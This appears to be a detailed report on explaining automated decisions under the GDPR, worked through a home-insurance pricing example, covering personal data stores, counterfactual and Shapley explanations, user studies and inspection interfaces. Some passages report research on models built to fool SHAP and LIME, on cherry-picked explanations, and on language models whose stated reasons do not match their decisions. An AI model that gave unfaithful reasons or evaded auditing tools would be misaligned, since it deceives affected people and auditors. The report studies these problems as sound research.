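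If the home insurer did the same, the customer would see one more node, which takes a score of 51.5 and outputs €300. With the rule displayed, she could also see the threshold of 45.

This would be much better for her, but an insurer might well refuse. It would have to put its price rule on the customer's computer, where a competitor could get hold of it. It would also have to trust a quote that her box calculated from her own sensors. She could leave a heater on a timer to make an empty flat look occupied, although she could do that just as easily if the app sent only a score.

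### Other personal data stores

Databox was one of many attempts to give people more control over their data. Crabtree and colleagues cite a World Economic Forum report that more than one new personal data store a week launched between January 2013 and January 2014. Few people used them. According to another report the researchers cite, people worried about the privacy and security of keeping their data in the cloud, as services such as Mydex required.

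The researchers compare Databox with three alternatives:

| System | Where the data are | What a company or its app gets |
|---|---|---|
| openPDS | On a smartphone or a hard drive at home | The answer to a query |
| HAT (Hub of All Things) | In a personal container on the user's side | Raw data, in return for a service |
| MyData | With the companies that already hold them | Raw data, if the user has authorised it |
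| IoT Databox | On a small computer at home | The result of an app's calculation |

Databox's own developers made the comparison, and their system unsurprisingly looks best in it. But they are right that where the calculation happens matters a great deal. With HAT, the customer could decide whether the insurer got her power readings, but if the insurer then calculated the score on its own servers, she would have nothing to inspect. MyData gives her one place to see and switch off the permissions she has granted, but it doesn't store her data or limit what companies do with it.

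openPDS is the closest to Databox because it also runs the calculation on the user's side and returns only the answer. Its developers could presumably have added an inspection interface. The Nottingham researchers instead emphasise that openPDS treats each user separately, whereas several members of a household can share and manage the data on a Databox.

### Consent as the only legal basis

The GDPR offers several legal bases for processing personal data, but a Databox app can use only consent. The customer can end the processing at any time by withdrawing her consent. The arbiter can then refuse the app any further access.

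Consent is an awkward basis for pricing insurance. It has to be freely given, which is doubtful if the insurer won't quote for anyone who refuses the app, or charges them a lot more. Withdrawing consent stops the app, but the insurer still has the score it received last month. To keep using that score, the insurer would probably rely on its contract with the customer, as insurers commonly do for their pricing. She could switch off the app believing she had ended the scoring, and still get a renewal price based on her old score of 51.5.

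Shared homes make consent harder still. If the customer has a flatmate, the power readings reveal when either of them is in. The Databox lets members of a household have their own accounts, and it can require everyone who shares some data to agree before any one of them deletes it. But the development kit that Lodge and colleagues describe treated all the data in an app as belonging to one person. They planned to address this in the next version.

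### What the researchers tested

Lodge and colleagues estimate that more than 3,000 people encountered the development kit over two years: about 200 at hackathons, 1,000 at the Mozilla Festival and other public events, and 2,000 at a technology showcase run by BT. Many of these encounters must have been slight, since they describe visitors to BT's five-day showcase as having "rubbed up against" the kit.

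The developers at the hackathons gave the most specific feedback. They easily understood how to join nodes, but beginners struggled with JavaScript, which they needed for anything unusual. Experienced developers wanted to see more of the data flow at a glance. One developer said that thinking of something to build was half the trouble, but visitors to the BT showcase suggested uses in insurance, banking and medical trials.

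The BT showcase also came closest to a trial of the inspection interface. Visitors saw an animation that responded to the mood of recent tweets and could click on parts of it to see how the app had processed the tweets. The researchers say that people broadly understood the kit and liked it, but they don't report asking anyone to explain a result.

They defend this approach by arguing that early usability tests can harm an idea, because developers start polishing details before they know whether they are building the right thing. That is reasonable for a rough prototype, and the feedback did lead to changes, including improvements to the inspection interface. But nobody knows whether an insurance customer would understand her score any better after using the interface, which is the most important question for her. Favourable reactions are weak evidence that she would, since the parents who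 felt they understood a privacy policy then failed a quiz on it.

The researchers could have run a simple experiment, giving people the same insurance score with either the interface or a short written explanation, then asking them which input had raised the score most and whether any step looked wrong. In 2019, Lodge and Crabtree were still waiting for the technology to mature before they could carry out a meaningful user evaluation, and they intended to evaluate how developers used their tools.

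In several of the papers, the researchers call the inspection interface a "nascent first step". Crabtree and colleagues describe the whole Databox model as "largely symbolic at this moment in time", though they add that it existed and that anyone could download the source code.

### What became of the Databox

The Databox project developed its first working version with the BBC, according to *Databox*, a page from the Nottingham research institute Horizon. In 2019, the BBC tested its own prototype, BBC Box, which ran the Databox software on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer the size of a bank card. Living With Data's *How is data used on BBC Box?* explains that the device brought together data about what people watched and listened to, and let them control who could access it.

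Viewing habits were a lower-stakes test than insurance. If the Databox inferred someone's taste incorrectly, she might get a poor recommendation, but she wouldn't pay €60 more a year for insurance.

BBC Box remained a prototype. BBC R&D's *Personal data stores* (September 2021) described it as an earlier experiment and said the team had since been exploring the latest personal data store technology. No insurer seems to have announced using a Databox for real quotes, so the home-insurance app probably never scored anyone's home.

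## Computed explanations: what would have changed the result

The home-insurance customer can follow her data through the Databox app to a score of 51.5, but the app doesn't show how that score leads to her €300 quote. She probably wants to know how she could have got the lower €240 price. The insurer could answer with a counterfactual explanation, a statement of which changes in her data would have produced a different result.

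*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed that companies tell people what would have changed the result instead of trying to explain how their models work. In the paper's example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and tells him that he would have got it if he earned £45,000. Researchers have since proposed more than 350 algorithms for computing such statements. In *Dun & Bradstreet*, the CJEU suggested that one might be a sufficient explanation.

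### Finding the nearest alternative

Call the customer's data x and the model's output f(x). The algorithm looks for alternative data, x′, that would give a target result, y′, while staying as close as possible to x. It does this by solving:

min over x′, max over λ:  λ(f(x′) − y′)² + dist(x, x′)

The first term is a penalty for missing the target, and the second is the distance between the real data and the alternative data, x′. The number λ sets how much a miss counts. The program finds the best x′ for one value of λ, then raises λ and repeats until the result is close enough to the target. The model stays fixed while the program adjusts the data, whereas training adjusts the model to fit the data.

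The answer depends heavily on how the program measures distance. If it simply added up raw differences, one year of age would count the same as one euro of income. Wachter and colleagues suggest this measure as a sensible first choice:

dist(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, which is how far a typical person's value lies from the median. A change therefore counts as small if people commonly differ by that much. Using this measure also tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

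The researchers tried several distance measures on a model that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, admission test score and race. With ordinary squared distance, the results included earlier grade averages of 8.4 for one student and −1.6 for another, both of which are impossible. They also included race values such as 0.3, although the data contained only 0 and 1. The researchers fixed the race values by running the search once with each permitted value and keeping the closer answer. With the measure above, the results became readable, such as "If your LSAT was 34.0, you would have an average predicted score". For the Black students, the changes listed also included being white.

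That is evidence that race affected those students' predictions. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, because changing something else may have produced a closer counterfactual.

A program can also hold a feature fixed. An insurer should do this with age when it gives advice, since customers cannot become younger. But if the researchers had held race fixed to make their advice more practical, they would have missed the evidence of bias.

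### Two answers for one quote

With occupancy *o* at 0.25, alarm use *a* at 0.60 and unlocked doors *d* at 0.10, the app's formula gave:

score = 100 × [0.5(1 − *o*) + 0.3(1 − *a*) + 0.2*d*] = 51.5

The lower price is for scores below 45, so she has to lose more than 6.5 points. She could do that with either of two changes:

| Change | Calculation | New value needed |
|---|---|---|
| More alarm use | 6.5 ÷ 30 = 0.217 | Above about 0.82 |
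| Higher occupancy | 6.5 ÷ 50 = 0.13 | Above 0.38 |

Both statements are true. To follow the first, she would have to set the alarm on 41 of every 50 outings instead of 30. To follow the second, she would have to spend more than three extra hours a day at home, which is hard for anyone who works elsewhere. Locking the door every time would lower her score only to 49.5.

In raw numbers, occupancy is the nearer change, at 0.13 against 0.217 for alarm use. If the median absolute deviation were 0.10 for occupancy and 0.25 for alarm use, dividing each change by it would give distances of 1.3 and 0.87, making alarm use nearer. An insurer that sends only the nearest counterfactual would therefore give her different advice depending on how it measures distance, a choice she never sees.

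The impractical statement may still be the more valuable one. She is always at home from midnight to six, but the app estimates her occupancy for those hours at 0.40. If the insurer corrected that estimate to 1, her average occupancy would rise to 0.40, her score would fall to 44, and she would pay €240 without changing her habits. If she heard only about the alarm, she would change her habits to make up for the app's mistake.

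The Databox can't compute either statement without the threshold of 45, so the insurer has to supply it or do the calculation itself. The insurer may hesitate, since a customer who can see the formula could put 0.82 into it and work out roughly where the threshold is.

### Dividing the score among its inputs

Feature attribution divides a model's output among its inputs to show how much each contributed. The best-known version uses Shapley values, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, who devised them for sharing the proceeds of cooperation. It needs a baseline, another set of data to compare the customer with. Here the baseline is an invented typical customer who scores 44 and pays €240:

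| Input | Typical customer | This customer | Effect on her score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupancy | 0.50 | 0.25 | +12.5 |
| Alarm use | 0.50 | 0.60 | −3 |
| Unlocked-door rate | 0.20 | 0.10 | −2 |
| Score | 44 | 51.5 | +7.5 |

She can now see why she pays more than most people. Her home seems to be empty more often, though her alarm and door habits are better than usual. She couldn't have learned this from the counterfactual about alarm use, which might even have made her think she was careless. But she couldn't tell from the attribution that using the alarm more would save her €60.

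The score is a plain sum, so each input has the same effect regardless of the others. The price is harder to divide because it jumps at 45. A Shapley value deals with this by switching the inputs from the baseline to the customer's values one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the effects. Suppose that the baseline is now a careful customer with an occupancy of 0.40, an alarm use of 0.80 and no unlocked doors, who scores 36:

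| Order of changes | Score after each change | Change that raises the price |
|---|---|---|
| Occupancy, alarm, door | 43.5, 49.5, 51.5 | Alarm |
| Occupancy, door, alarm | 43.5, 45.5, 51.5 | Door |
| Alarm, occupancy, door | 42, 49.5, 51.5 | Occupancy |
| Alarm, door, occupancy | 42, 44, 51.5 | Occupancy |
| Door, occupancy, alarm | 38, 45.5, 51.5 | Occupancy |
| Door, alarm, occupancy | 38, 44, 51.5 | Occupancy |

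Occupancy raises the price in four of the six orders, so it gets four-sixths of the extra €60, or €40. The alarm and the door get €10 each. With the typical customer as the baseline, occupancy would get the full €60. Both attributions are correct, so an insurer that sends one without stating the baseline has given an incomplete explanation. The €10 for the door is also easy to misread, because locking it more often wouldn't save her anything unless she changed something else too.

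Ten inputs can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, so SHAP, the most widely used software for this, usually has to take shortcuts. LIME, another popular method, fits a simple model to the complex model's behaviour near the person's data.

Shapley values are hard to explain in plain language. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (2024) gave participants in a healthcare comprehension test four descriptions of the percentages they had seen. One began, "A representative importance of this feature's value relative to the baseline value", wording that few insurance customers would find helpful.

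### Experiments with lay people

The largest recent experiment comes from the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator. For *Credit where credit is due* (2025), Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues asked 8,860 adults to imagine they had applied for credit and to accept or challenge an algorithm's decision. Each participant judged five applications and earned money for correct answers. The algorithm had wrongly rejected three of the five. It used incorrect data in one case, relied on a single factor in another, and ignored relevant facts in the third, such as an income of £280,000.

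The researchers randomly gave each participant one of four explanations. The simplest listed all the available data, with their sources and the averages for past applicants. Another listed only the factors the algorithm had used, with their importance and direction, much like a simple feature attribution. A third combined the two, and the last added the exact decision rule. The table shows the results for the simplest explanation, and how many percentage points the others were above or below it:

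| | All the data | Factors used | Combination | Combination and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements overall | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Spotted incorrect data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Spotted reliance on one factor | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Spotted that relevant facts were ignored | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Felt confident about challenging errors | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

People who learned more about the algorithm's logic became more confident and less accurate. Belton and colleagues suspect that participants switched from asking whether the rule made sense to checking whether the algorithm had followed it. That is plausible, though the experiment wasn't designed to test it. Every participant received an explanation, so the results can't show whether having one is better than having none.

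No participant saw a counterfactual, but the decision rule comes closest because it includes the threshold. This is a bad sign for someone who needs to challenge the rule itself. It matters less to the insurance customer, whose problem is incorrect data.

Experiments with counterfactuals have had mixed results. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, had 288 people decide on eight loan applications with different kinds of help from an AI. Participants found counterfactuals less understandable than other explanations but made more accurate decisions with them, mainly because they followed the AI more often when it was right. Feature-based explanations did not improve accuracy. However, the participants were acting as lenders, and a rejected applicant gains little from being more willing to agree with the AI.

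In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), Röber, Goedhart and colleagues asked 236 people to estimate house prices with the help of an AI. Some saw a single counterfactual, such as one floor area that would have changed the prediction, while others saw a range of such values. Those who saw ranges made significantly better estimates than people who saw no explanation. Single counterfactuals and importance scores gave no significant improvement, and none of the explanations made people better at predicting the AI's output.

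The differences between the kinds of explanation were not significant, so Röber and colleagues go too far in calling ranges clearly superior. But ranges are easy to provide. The insurer could write "any alarm use above 82%" instead of a single figure.

*Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos) reports the experiments closest to the customer's situation. Participants acted as career counsellors for students whose internship applications had failed. They read the rejection letter and chose courses for the student to take before reapplying, as quickly as possible. Some letters contained a counterfactual, and others contained only "reason codes", a list of the features that had counted most. The software that wrote the letters had no data on when each course was available.

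Letters with reason codes and letters with one counterfactual led to about the same number of successful reapplications. When the recommended courses clashed with the timetable, students whose counsellors had the counterfactual got in later, because the counsellors tended to stick to its advice. Letters with two counterfactuals led to more acceptances than reason codes did, but the delays remained. Participants liked reason codes least, even though they did well with them.

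Similarly, an insurer doesn't know that a customer's dog sets off the motion sensor whenever she leaves the alarm on. If the insurer's letter mentions only the alarm, she may conclude that she can't get the lower price.

None of these researchers followed a real complaint to its outcome, so it remains unknown whether computed explanations help people get decisions reversed. The outcome would also depend on who reviews the complaint. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) had participants act as lenders using an AI's predictions. They were more likely to override the AI when an explanation showed that the AI penalised women or non-white borrowers. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations.

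### Choosing among true explanations

Several counterfactuals are usually true at once, so someone has to choose which ones the customer sees. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, point out that the best choice depends on what she wants to do. If she wants a better result next time, she needs to hear about things she can change. If she wants to contest the decision, she may need to hear about things she can't change, such as her race or age, because often the company shouldn't have used them.

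A company's own interests can also affect which counterfactual it gives. An insurer that wanted to avoid a dispute could truthfully tell the customer about the alarm without mentioning occupancy. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) reviews experiments in which the person choosing could often find a valid counterfactual that left out a sensitive feature. Sending every counterfactual isn't a realistic remedy. Huang and Grote note that the number needed to rule out discrimination grows exponentially with the number of suspect features, because a model might treat white men differently without treating all white people or all men differently.

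Even an honest selection may be weak evidence of a mistake. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, consider an applicant who learns that asking for a larger loan would have improved her chances. That looks absurd, and it suggests that the model is wrong somewhere near her case. But the model may be wrong about the larger loan and right to refuse the one she requested. They argue that a company should reverse a decision for any of these reasons:

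- It had incorrect information about the person, and the correct information would have changed the result.
- Other models that are just as well supported by the data disagree about her.
- It overlooked further evidence that would have outweighed the rest.

The insurance customer has a case of the first kind, and the counterfactual about occupancy would show her that the error affects her price.

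Attributions can differ even when nobody is choosing strategically. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) compares two closely related methods of measuring how much each feature contributed to a result, using data on 1,000 German credit applicants. The two methods identified the same features as most important in 87.7% of cases, so roughly one applicant in eight could get a different main reason depending on the method.

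### Advice that fails

A counterfactual describes the model that produced the result. If the insurer lowered its threshold from 45 to 42 before renewal, a customer who had raised her alarm use to 0.82 would score 44.9 and still pay €300. She would have needed to raise her alarm use to about 0.92. Unless the insurer promises to honour its advice, it should at least say how long the counterfactual will stay valid.

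Following a recommendation may also improve a model's prediction without reducing the actual risk. Fernandes Machado and Huang (2026), in *From Explaining to Enabling*, computed recommendations from 57,832 flood-insurance claims in Florida and 98,058 synthetic car-insurance policies with driving data. For one flood customer, moving her belongings upstairs would lower her predicted loss ratio from 0.46 to 0.31. But the upper bound for the new prediction was 0.56, higher than the original figure, so the improvement might not have been real.

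They call a recommendation reliable if the actual outcome is likely to meet the target, and they screened for this at 80% confidence. In the car-insurance test sample, only 0.2% to 3.8% of the recommendations passed, depending on the technique. The test is demanding because individual claims depend so much on luck. It also doesn't measure whether the customer gets what she was promised. If the insurer prices by the model's prediction, she gets the lower premium even if her risk hasn't fallen. She would lose out later if the insurer retrained the model on new claims and the supposed improvement vanished.

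Readers may also draw the wrong conclusions from a correct statement. Someone told that a bank refused her a loan because her account balance was too low is likely to assume that any higher balance would have been enough. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) shows that such assumptions can fail for complex models, and proposes attaching a card stating which conclusions are safe. The home-insurance formula doesn't need one, because more alarm use always lowers the score.

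### Manipulated attributions

A company can also build a model that makes the explanation software produce misleading results, as Slack and colleagues demonstrated in 2020. SHAP and LIME test a model on altered records, many of which look unlike any real person's. The researchers built models that discriminated when a record looked real and used a harmless feature when it looked artificial. The software then reported the harmless feature as the most important.

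In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), Bordt and colleagues argue more broadly that when a company and the person affected have opposing interests, the company can use the many technical choices in these methods to get the explanation that suits it.

Newer work has improved detection without solving the problem. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeats the attack by Slack and colleagues and tests a measure called AXE, which always rated the correct explanation above the misleading ones. But according to the survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a company can disguise an unfair model even when its predictions are public, if the auditor relies on explanations computed afterwards. An auditor who can inspect the model itself is in a much stronger position,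 as is a regulator who can demand access to it, but a customer can do neither.

### Reasons written by a language model

Companies increasingly use language models to write to their customers. A language model that only puts the result of a separate formula into words has no special insight into the formula. It can give the right reasons only if the company supplies the numbers, and its fluent prose may add little to them. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) tested whether such prose helps, using a forecasting model. Predictions of how the model's output would change were right 53.3% of the time with SHAP values alone and 57.9% with a written narrative as well, a difference that was not statistically significant.

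If the language model made the decision itself, the reasons it gives may not be the ones that drove the decision. Researchers can check by changing the facts it mentions and seeing whether its decision changes. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) describes language models as unreliable at saying what change would have reversed their own decisions. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports that larger models do much better, and that each doubling in size went with a 12-point rise in how often the model's proposed change reversed its decision.

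There is also encouraging evidence that a model's reasons help others predict what it will do. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that these reasons raised the accuracy of such predictions by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Even for the best models, though, they corrected only about a third of the predictions that would otherwise have been wrong, and past a modest level of ability, larger models were not consistently better. In one failure, a model explained its choice in a dilemma about hitting pedestrians, then contradicted that explanation when the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders. This kind of failure would worry an applicant who suspected discrimination.

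A true reason for a decision can still be bad advice about how to change it. Suppose a bank refuses someone because of both her low income and a recent default. A letter that mentions only her income is accurate, but she could double her income and be refused again because of the default. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) tests language models' explanations of why a computer system denied someone's request. A judge rates whether the stated reasons are true, and separately whether the system would allow the request if the person changed exactly those facts and nothing else.

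A lender could run the second check automatically before sending a letter, by changing the stated facts and putting the application through its system again. This would catch useless advice with little extra work, though it wouldn't reveal a factor the letter had left out.

### The case for computed explanations

Defenders of counterfactuals can answer several of these objections. Wachter and colleagues recommended giving people several different counterfactuals rather than one, partly so that people could check their data for mistakes. The insurance customer would then hear about occupancy as well as the alarm. They also thought that explanations of individual decisions were not a good way to find systematic bias, and preferred statistical analysis of many decisions for that purpose. On that view, it is unfair to fault counterfactuals for failing to expose a discriminatory model, although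 a company could still use them to hide one.

"Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box" proposes that companies provide these explanations for favourable decisions too, whether or not Article 22 applies. Home-insurance customers would then not have to argue about whether a quote is a decision. The demand is modest, because a company can compute a counterfactual easily and without publishing its model.

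Fernandes Machado and Huang partly fix the problem of unreliable advice by adding their reliability test to the search, so that the program rejects changes for which the model's prediction is too uncertain. The customer may have to change more as a result, but for high-risk customers in their examples, the predicted reduction in risk was also larger.

Huang and Grote propose letting people query the model themselves a limited number of times, which is the most promising answer to selective explanations. The customer could enter the correct occupancy for her nights and see the price fall to €240, whatever the insurer had chosen to tell her. The limit would make it harder for competitors to reconstruct the model. But she would have to know which inputs the model uses, and she would think of trying her nights only if she had seen that the app had got them wrong.

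## Whether an inspection interface can satisfy the GDPR

A home-insurance customer will dispute the app's estimate of her nights only if she knows it is wrong. The Databox's inspection interface would show her the error, because it displays a trace, a record of each step from her data to the result. But the GDPR requires an explanation and does not prescribe how to display it, so an insurer that offers such an interface could still fall short of its duties.

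The test below assumes that the €300 quote is a solely automated decision, so that the full duty to explain applies.

### The data used and the procedure applied

The CJEU requires companies to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to a person's data. A trace is strong evidence of the procedure because the software writes it while calculating the result. Without a trace, an employee has to reconstruct the calculation months later and may describe how the system was supposed to work rather than how it worked.

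The trace has to include the calculation. Zieglmeier and Pretschner built a system that logs every use of a person's data, but they acknowledge that this isn't enough when an algorithm uses the data. A customer who read the entry "Power meter read on 3 June at 02:00" would learn that the insurer used her readings, but not that low readings at night made her home look empty.

For the €300 quote, the screen should show:

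- her average power use and the app's estimate of her occupancy for each part of the day
- her alarm and unlocked-door rates
- the formula with her numbers in it, and the score of 51.5
- the rule that scores of 45 or more cost €300
- anything else that affected the price, or a statement that nothing did

The insurer has to supply the last two items from its own servers. It can't leave out the threshold of 45 just because it considers that number a trade secret, since an authority or court has to decide whether the customer may see it.

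The insurer should also use the same names for data and purposes as in its privacy notice. *Qualitative In-Depth Analysis of GDPR Data Subject Access Requests and Responses* reports that major online services' replies could not be matched to their privacy policies because the information was too vague.

Even a complete trace doesn't show why occupancy counts for half the score. The insurer has to add the reason, such as "Burglars break into empty homes more often."

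### A summary above the trace

A full trace, with every meter reading in it, would be far too long to count as concise and intelligible under Article 12.

A summary without a trace would also be inadequate, because the insurer could leave out the one estimate that is wrong. *Setting the Course, but Forgetting to Steer* (2025), a study of the data that Instagram, TikTok and YouTube let users download, concludes that no single presentation can meet all the requirements. It proposes a second layer, a dashboard designed around the user.

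The insurer's first screen should therefore give the price, the score, the threshold and the main reason, which is that the home appeared empty 75% of the time. Tapping "75%" should open the estimates for the four parts of the day, and tapping an estimate should open the readings it is based on. The customer should be able to save or print all this in case she needs it for a complaint.

### What the price means for the customer

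A display of data flows doesn't include the significance or envisaged consequences of the processing unless the company adds them. The trace of this quote ends at €300, so the customer can't tell from it whether an employee looked at the quote, or whether a score of 60 next year would raise her price or end her cover.

The insurer should tell the policyholder on the screen that software alone set her price and that she pays €60 a year more than someone with a score below 45. It should also tell her which month's score will determine her renewal price, so that she knows how long she has to change her score. If the insurer also uses the score to decide whether to renew her policy or investigate her claims, it should tell her that too.

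### From the display to a correction

If the customer spots the mistake about her nights, she needs a way to get it corrected. Article 16 gives her a right to have inaccurate data corrected, and the regulators' 2018 guidelines apply this right to conclusions about a person as well as to the data behind them. The formula uses the 40% probability as a measure of how often she is at home, and it is much too low for that purpose, even though the insurer might object that a probability isn't false just because she was at home.

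The screen should have a "Correct this" button next to the estimate. When she presses it, the app should show the price she would pay if she is right and send the trace to an employee who has the authority to change the quote. The employee should be able to check her claim against data the insurer already has. If the door sensor shows that she came home in the evening and nobody left before morning, that is good evidence that she was there.

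An opening screen that meets all four duties could read:

> **Your home insurance quote: €300 a year**
>
> Our software set this price. No employee reviewed it.
>
> Your risk score is 51.5. Scores below 45 cost €240.
>
> The main reason is that your home appeared empty 75% of the time. We estimated this from your electricity use. Between midnight and 6 am, we put the chance that you were home at only 40%.
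>
> Were you usually home at night? Tap "Correct this". If you were there every night, your score would be 44 and your price €240.
>
> An employee will check this, or any other objection, within five working days.
>
> We will use your latest score for your renewal price in May.
>
> **See every step**

### How people coped with similar displays

Nobody seems to have tested a screen like this on insurance customers, but researchers have tested several tools that show people their data and where it went.

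Karlstad University in Sweden developed an inspection interface called the Data Track. It shows a person's data at the top of the screen and online services at the bottom. When she clicks on a service, arrows point to the data it has about her. The researchers tested it in three rounds with 13 to 16 people each, using an online shopping scenario. Participants generally identified which data they had sent to which company.

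Many of them had trouble telling the data on their own computer from the data on the company's servers. A later version displayed location histories exported from Google, and several of its 16 testers thought their copy was still synchronised with Google's. *Visualizing Exports of Personal Data by Exercising the Right of Data Portability* also reports this confusion. An insurance customer who corrects an estimate on her Databox could similarly assume that the insurer has the new figure. The app should tell her when the insurer receives the correction, and again when it changes the price.

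Bier, Kühne and Beyerer developed PrivacyInsight, which shows all of a person's data along the paths it took and lets her exercise her other rights from the same display. In their user study, it was the most usable and complete of the dashboards they compared. The result is encouraging, but they were evaluating their own tool, and people can find a dashboard easy to use without understanding a decision.

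The results were much worse when people had to work out what a company used their data for. In *Usability testing report V2* (Milošević, Raschke and colleagues, 2019), 18 people used a dashboard built from an event log. They imagined being customers of an online shop and answered questions about how it used their data. When asked what the shop used their "browser data" for, three people gave all the correct purposes, three gave some of them, and ten gave none. Several of the wrong answers included "arts" and "charity". Half the participants failed to find out that the shop processed data outside the EU.

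The charts also kept changing as new events came in, and one participant wrote, "Why does it move? Make it stop!" An insurer should therefore freeze the display at the moment of the quote. Parts of the dashboard failed to load for some people, which made the test somewhat unfair. But most participants were young and confident with computers, so a typical group of insurance customers would probably struggle at least as much.

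Zieglmeier and Pretschner tested their log on twelve master's students in computer science. The students worked on a project for two months and then analysed the data it had produced about them, while the log let each student see who had used their data. Most found the system trustworthy and easy to use, and several felt safer. But one student, whose data others accessed more than 100 times a week, soon lost track and stopped looking into the details. An insurance customer has an easier task because she starts from one surprising price rather than a list of everything that happened.

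Seeing their data can also reassure people when perhaps it shouldn't. Ruhr University Bochum's *Transparent data collection increases trust among users* (2021) describes a study of Google's My Activity page, which shows people the data Google stores about them. After viewing it, 40% of the 153 participants were less concerned about Google's data collection, and 15% were more concerned. An insurer that measured only customers' satisfaction with its display could easily mistake this reassurance for understanding. It would learn more by giving test customers a trace containing a mistake and counting how many find it.

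### Displays built for experts

Specialists who assess apps need a different kind of display. Assessor View, a prototype from Paderborn University in Germany, analyses an Android app's code without running it. The software finds code that collects personal data, traces what the app does with it, and translates this into a standard privacy vocabulary. If an app reads a phone's latitude and joins it to other text, the specialist sees that the app collects and combines a GPS coordinate, and gets a warning if the code does nothing to disguise whose location it is.

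This shows what an app can do with anyone's location, but not what it did with one customer's location in June, so Assessor View couldn't explain her quote.

For *Between Law and Code*, Khedkar, Schlichtig and colleagues interviewed 16 privacy experts, 14 of whom tried the tool on a demonstration app. They gave it a usability score of 75.41 out of 100, above the usual benchmark of 68. But more than 40% thought they would need a technical person's help to use it, although the experts averaged nearly eleven years' experience in privacy or law. One objected that the purpose of processing is hard to detect from source code. For the same reason, a customer's trace can't show the consequences of a score.

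Diagrams of real apps often have more than 100 nodes, which Khedkar and colleagues consider too many for a person to interpret usefully. In *Visualizing Privacy-Relevant Data Flows in Android Applications* (2025), 12 participants completed three tasks with a related tool, SliceViz. Its dashboard helped only partly, and they had to inspect the detailed data flow for a full assessment. An insurer that gave customers only its engineers' diagram would be asking them to do something that specialists find hard.

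Expert tools could still help customers indirectly. In *Source Code-Driven GDPR Documentation*, Khedkar, Schlichtig and Bodden extended Assessor View to draft a company's Article 30 records of processing. All six privacy experts who tried it in July 2025 found the draft a useful starting point. One liked having an alternative to "just having to trust whatever the developers tell you". An auditor could use such a tool to check whether the insurer's app reads data that never appear on the customer's screen.

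### Keeping a record that people can trust

#### Steps on other companies' servers

If a broker supplies a flood score, the insurer's trace can show the customer the score but not how the broker calculated it. The insurer should therefore require the broker to keep a record of each calculation under a shared reference number.

Zieglmeier and Pretschner think complete logging may be realistic only in fairly closed environments, such as a company's internal systems or a government institution. An insurer with three suppliers could probably manage it, but an advertising network with hundreds of partners would find it much harder.

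#### Personal data in the log

The log is a sensitive collection of personal data. A record of when the customer's home looked empty would be very useful to a burglar. An expert interviewed by Khedkar and colleagues gave the example of a bank that logs its customers' transfers. That log becomes a second place where the bank stores their data, and an IT administrator may be able to read it.

Logs can also expose employees. Zieglmeier and Pretschner point out that a record of who looked at someone's data is personal data about the person who looked. A customer may need to know that an underwriter reviewed her quote, but she doesn't necessarily need the underwriter's name.

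#### How long to keep it

The GDPR doesn't allow companies to keep personal data longer than they need it, but an insurer that deletes the inputs too soon can't explain the price. A meter that reports every ten seconds produces more than three million readings a year, while the insurer calculates each month's score from four averages of them. The insurer could delete the readings after three months and keep the averages, estimates, score and price until the customer can no longer challenge the quote.

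After that deletion, nobody could check whether the averages were right, so the app should warn the customer and offer her a copy of the readings first. For scores covered by Germany's section 37a, the minimum is a year.

#### Model versions

The insurer must also keep the version of the formula that produced the quote. Suppose the insurer later changes the weights for occupancy, alarm use and unlocked doors from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The customer's old data would now give a score of 42 and a price of €240. An employee who used the new formula to answer her complaint would explain the wrong price.

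#### Proof that the trace is real

A customer also needs some assurance that the insurer didn't make up the trace after she complained. The insurer can provide this by sending her a digitally signed copy with the quote. The signature shows who issued the record and whether anyone has changed it since, but not whether the record was true in the first place.

A further check is replay, which involves running the saved data through the saved version of the formula to see whether the result is the same. The customer could do this herself with a calculator and would get 51.5, which means €300. Replay would expose a trace that didn't fit her price, but it couldn't rule out a hidden rule. If the insurer secretly charged €300 to everyone who seemed unlikely to switch, her trace could still look correct.

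An outside auditor could find such a rule by replaying many quotes. If some customers with scores below 45 had paid €300, the displayed formula couldn't be the whole explanation. The auditor should choose the quotes at random from payment records, because an insurer that prepared the list itself could leave out cases that don't fit the formula. The expert in CK's case wanted a similar comparison of scores.

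Zieglmeier and Pretschner acknowledge that their system requires people to trust the company to some extent, because it controls the servers that hold the log. They suggest more secure storage, and they published their code so that anyone could examine it. For an insurer, I expect regular audits to matter more than either, because secure storage can also preserve a false record.

### Whether individuals should have to do the checking

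In "Slave to the Algorithm?", Edwards and Veale warned of a "transparency fallacy", the belief that enough information lets people protect themselves, when most lack the means to use it. They also thought individual explanations were a poor way to discover unfairness towards groups.

The app would tend to repeat the mistake behind the €300 quote for other people who switch everything off at night to save money, and could overcharge poorer households in particular. A customer couldn't discover this pattern from her own trace, however clear it was. The interface could make the unfairness worse if only people with time to complain got their estimates corrected.

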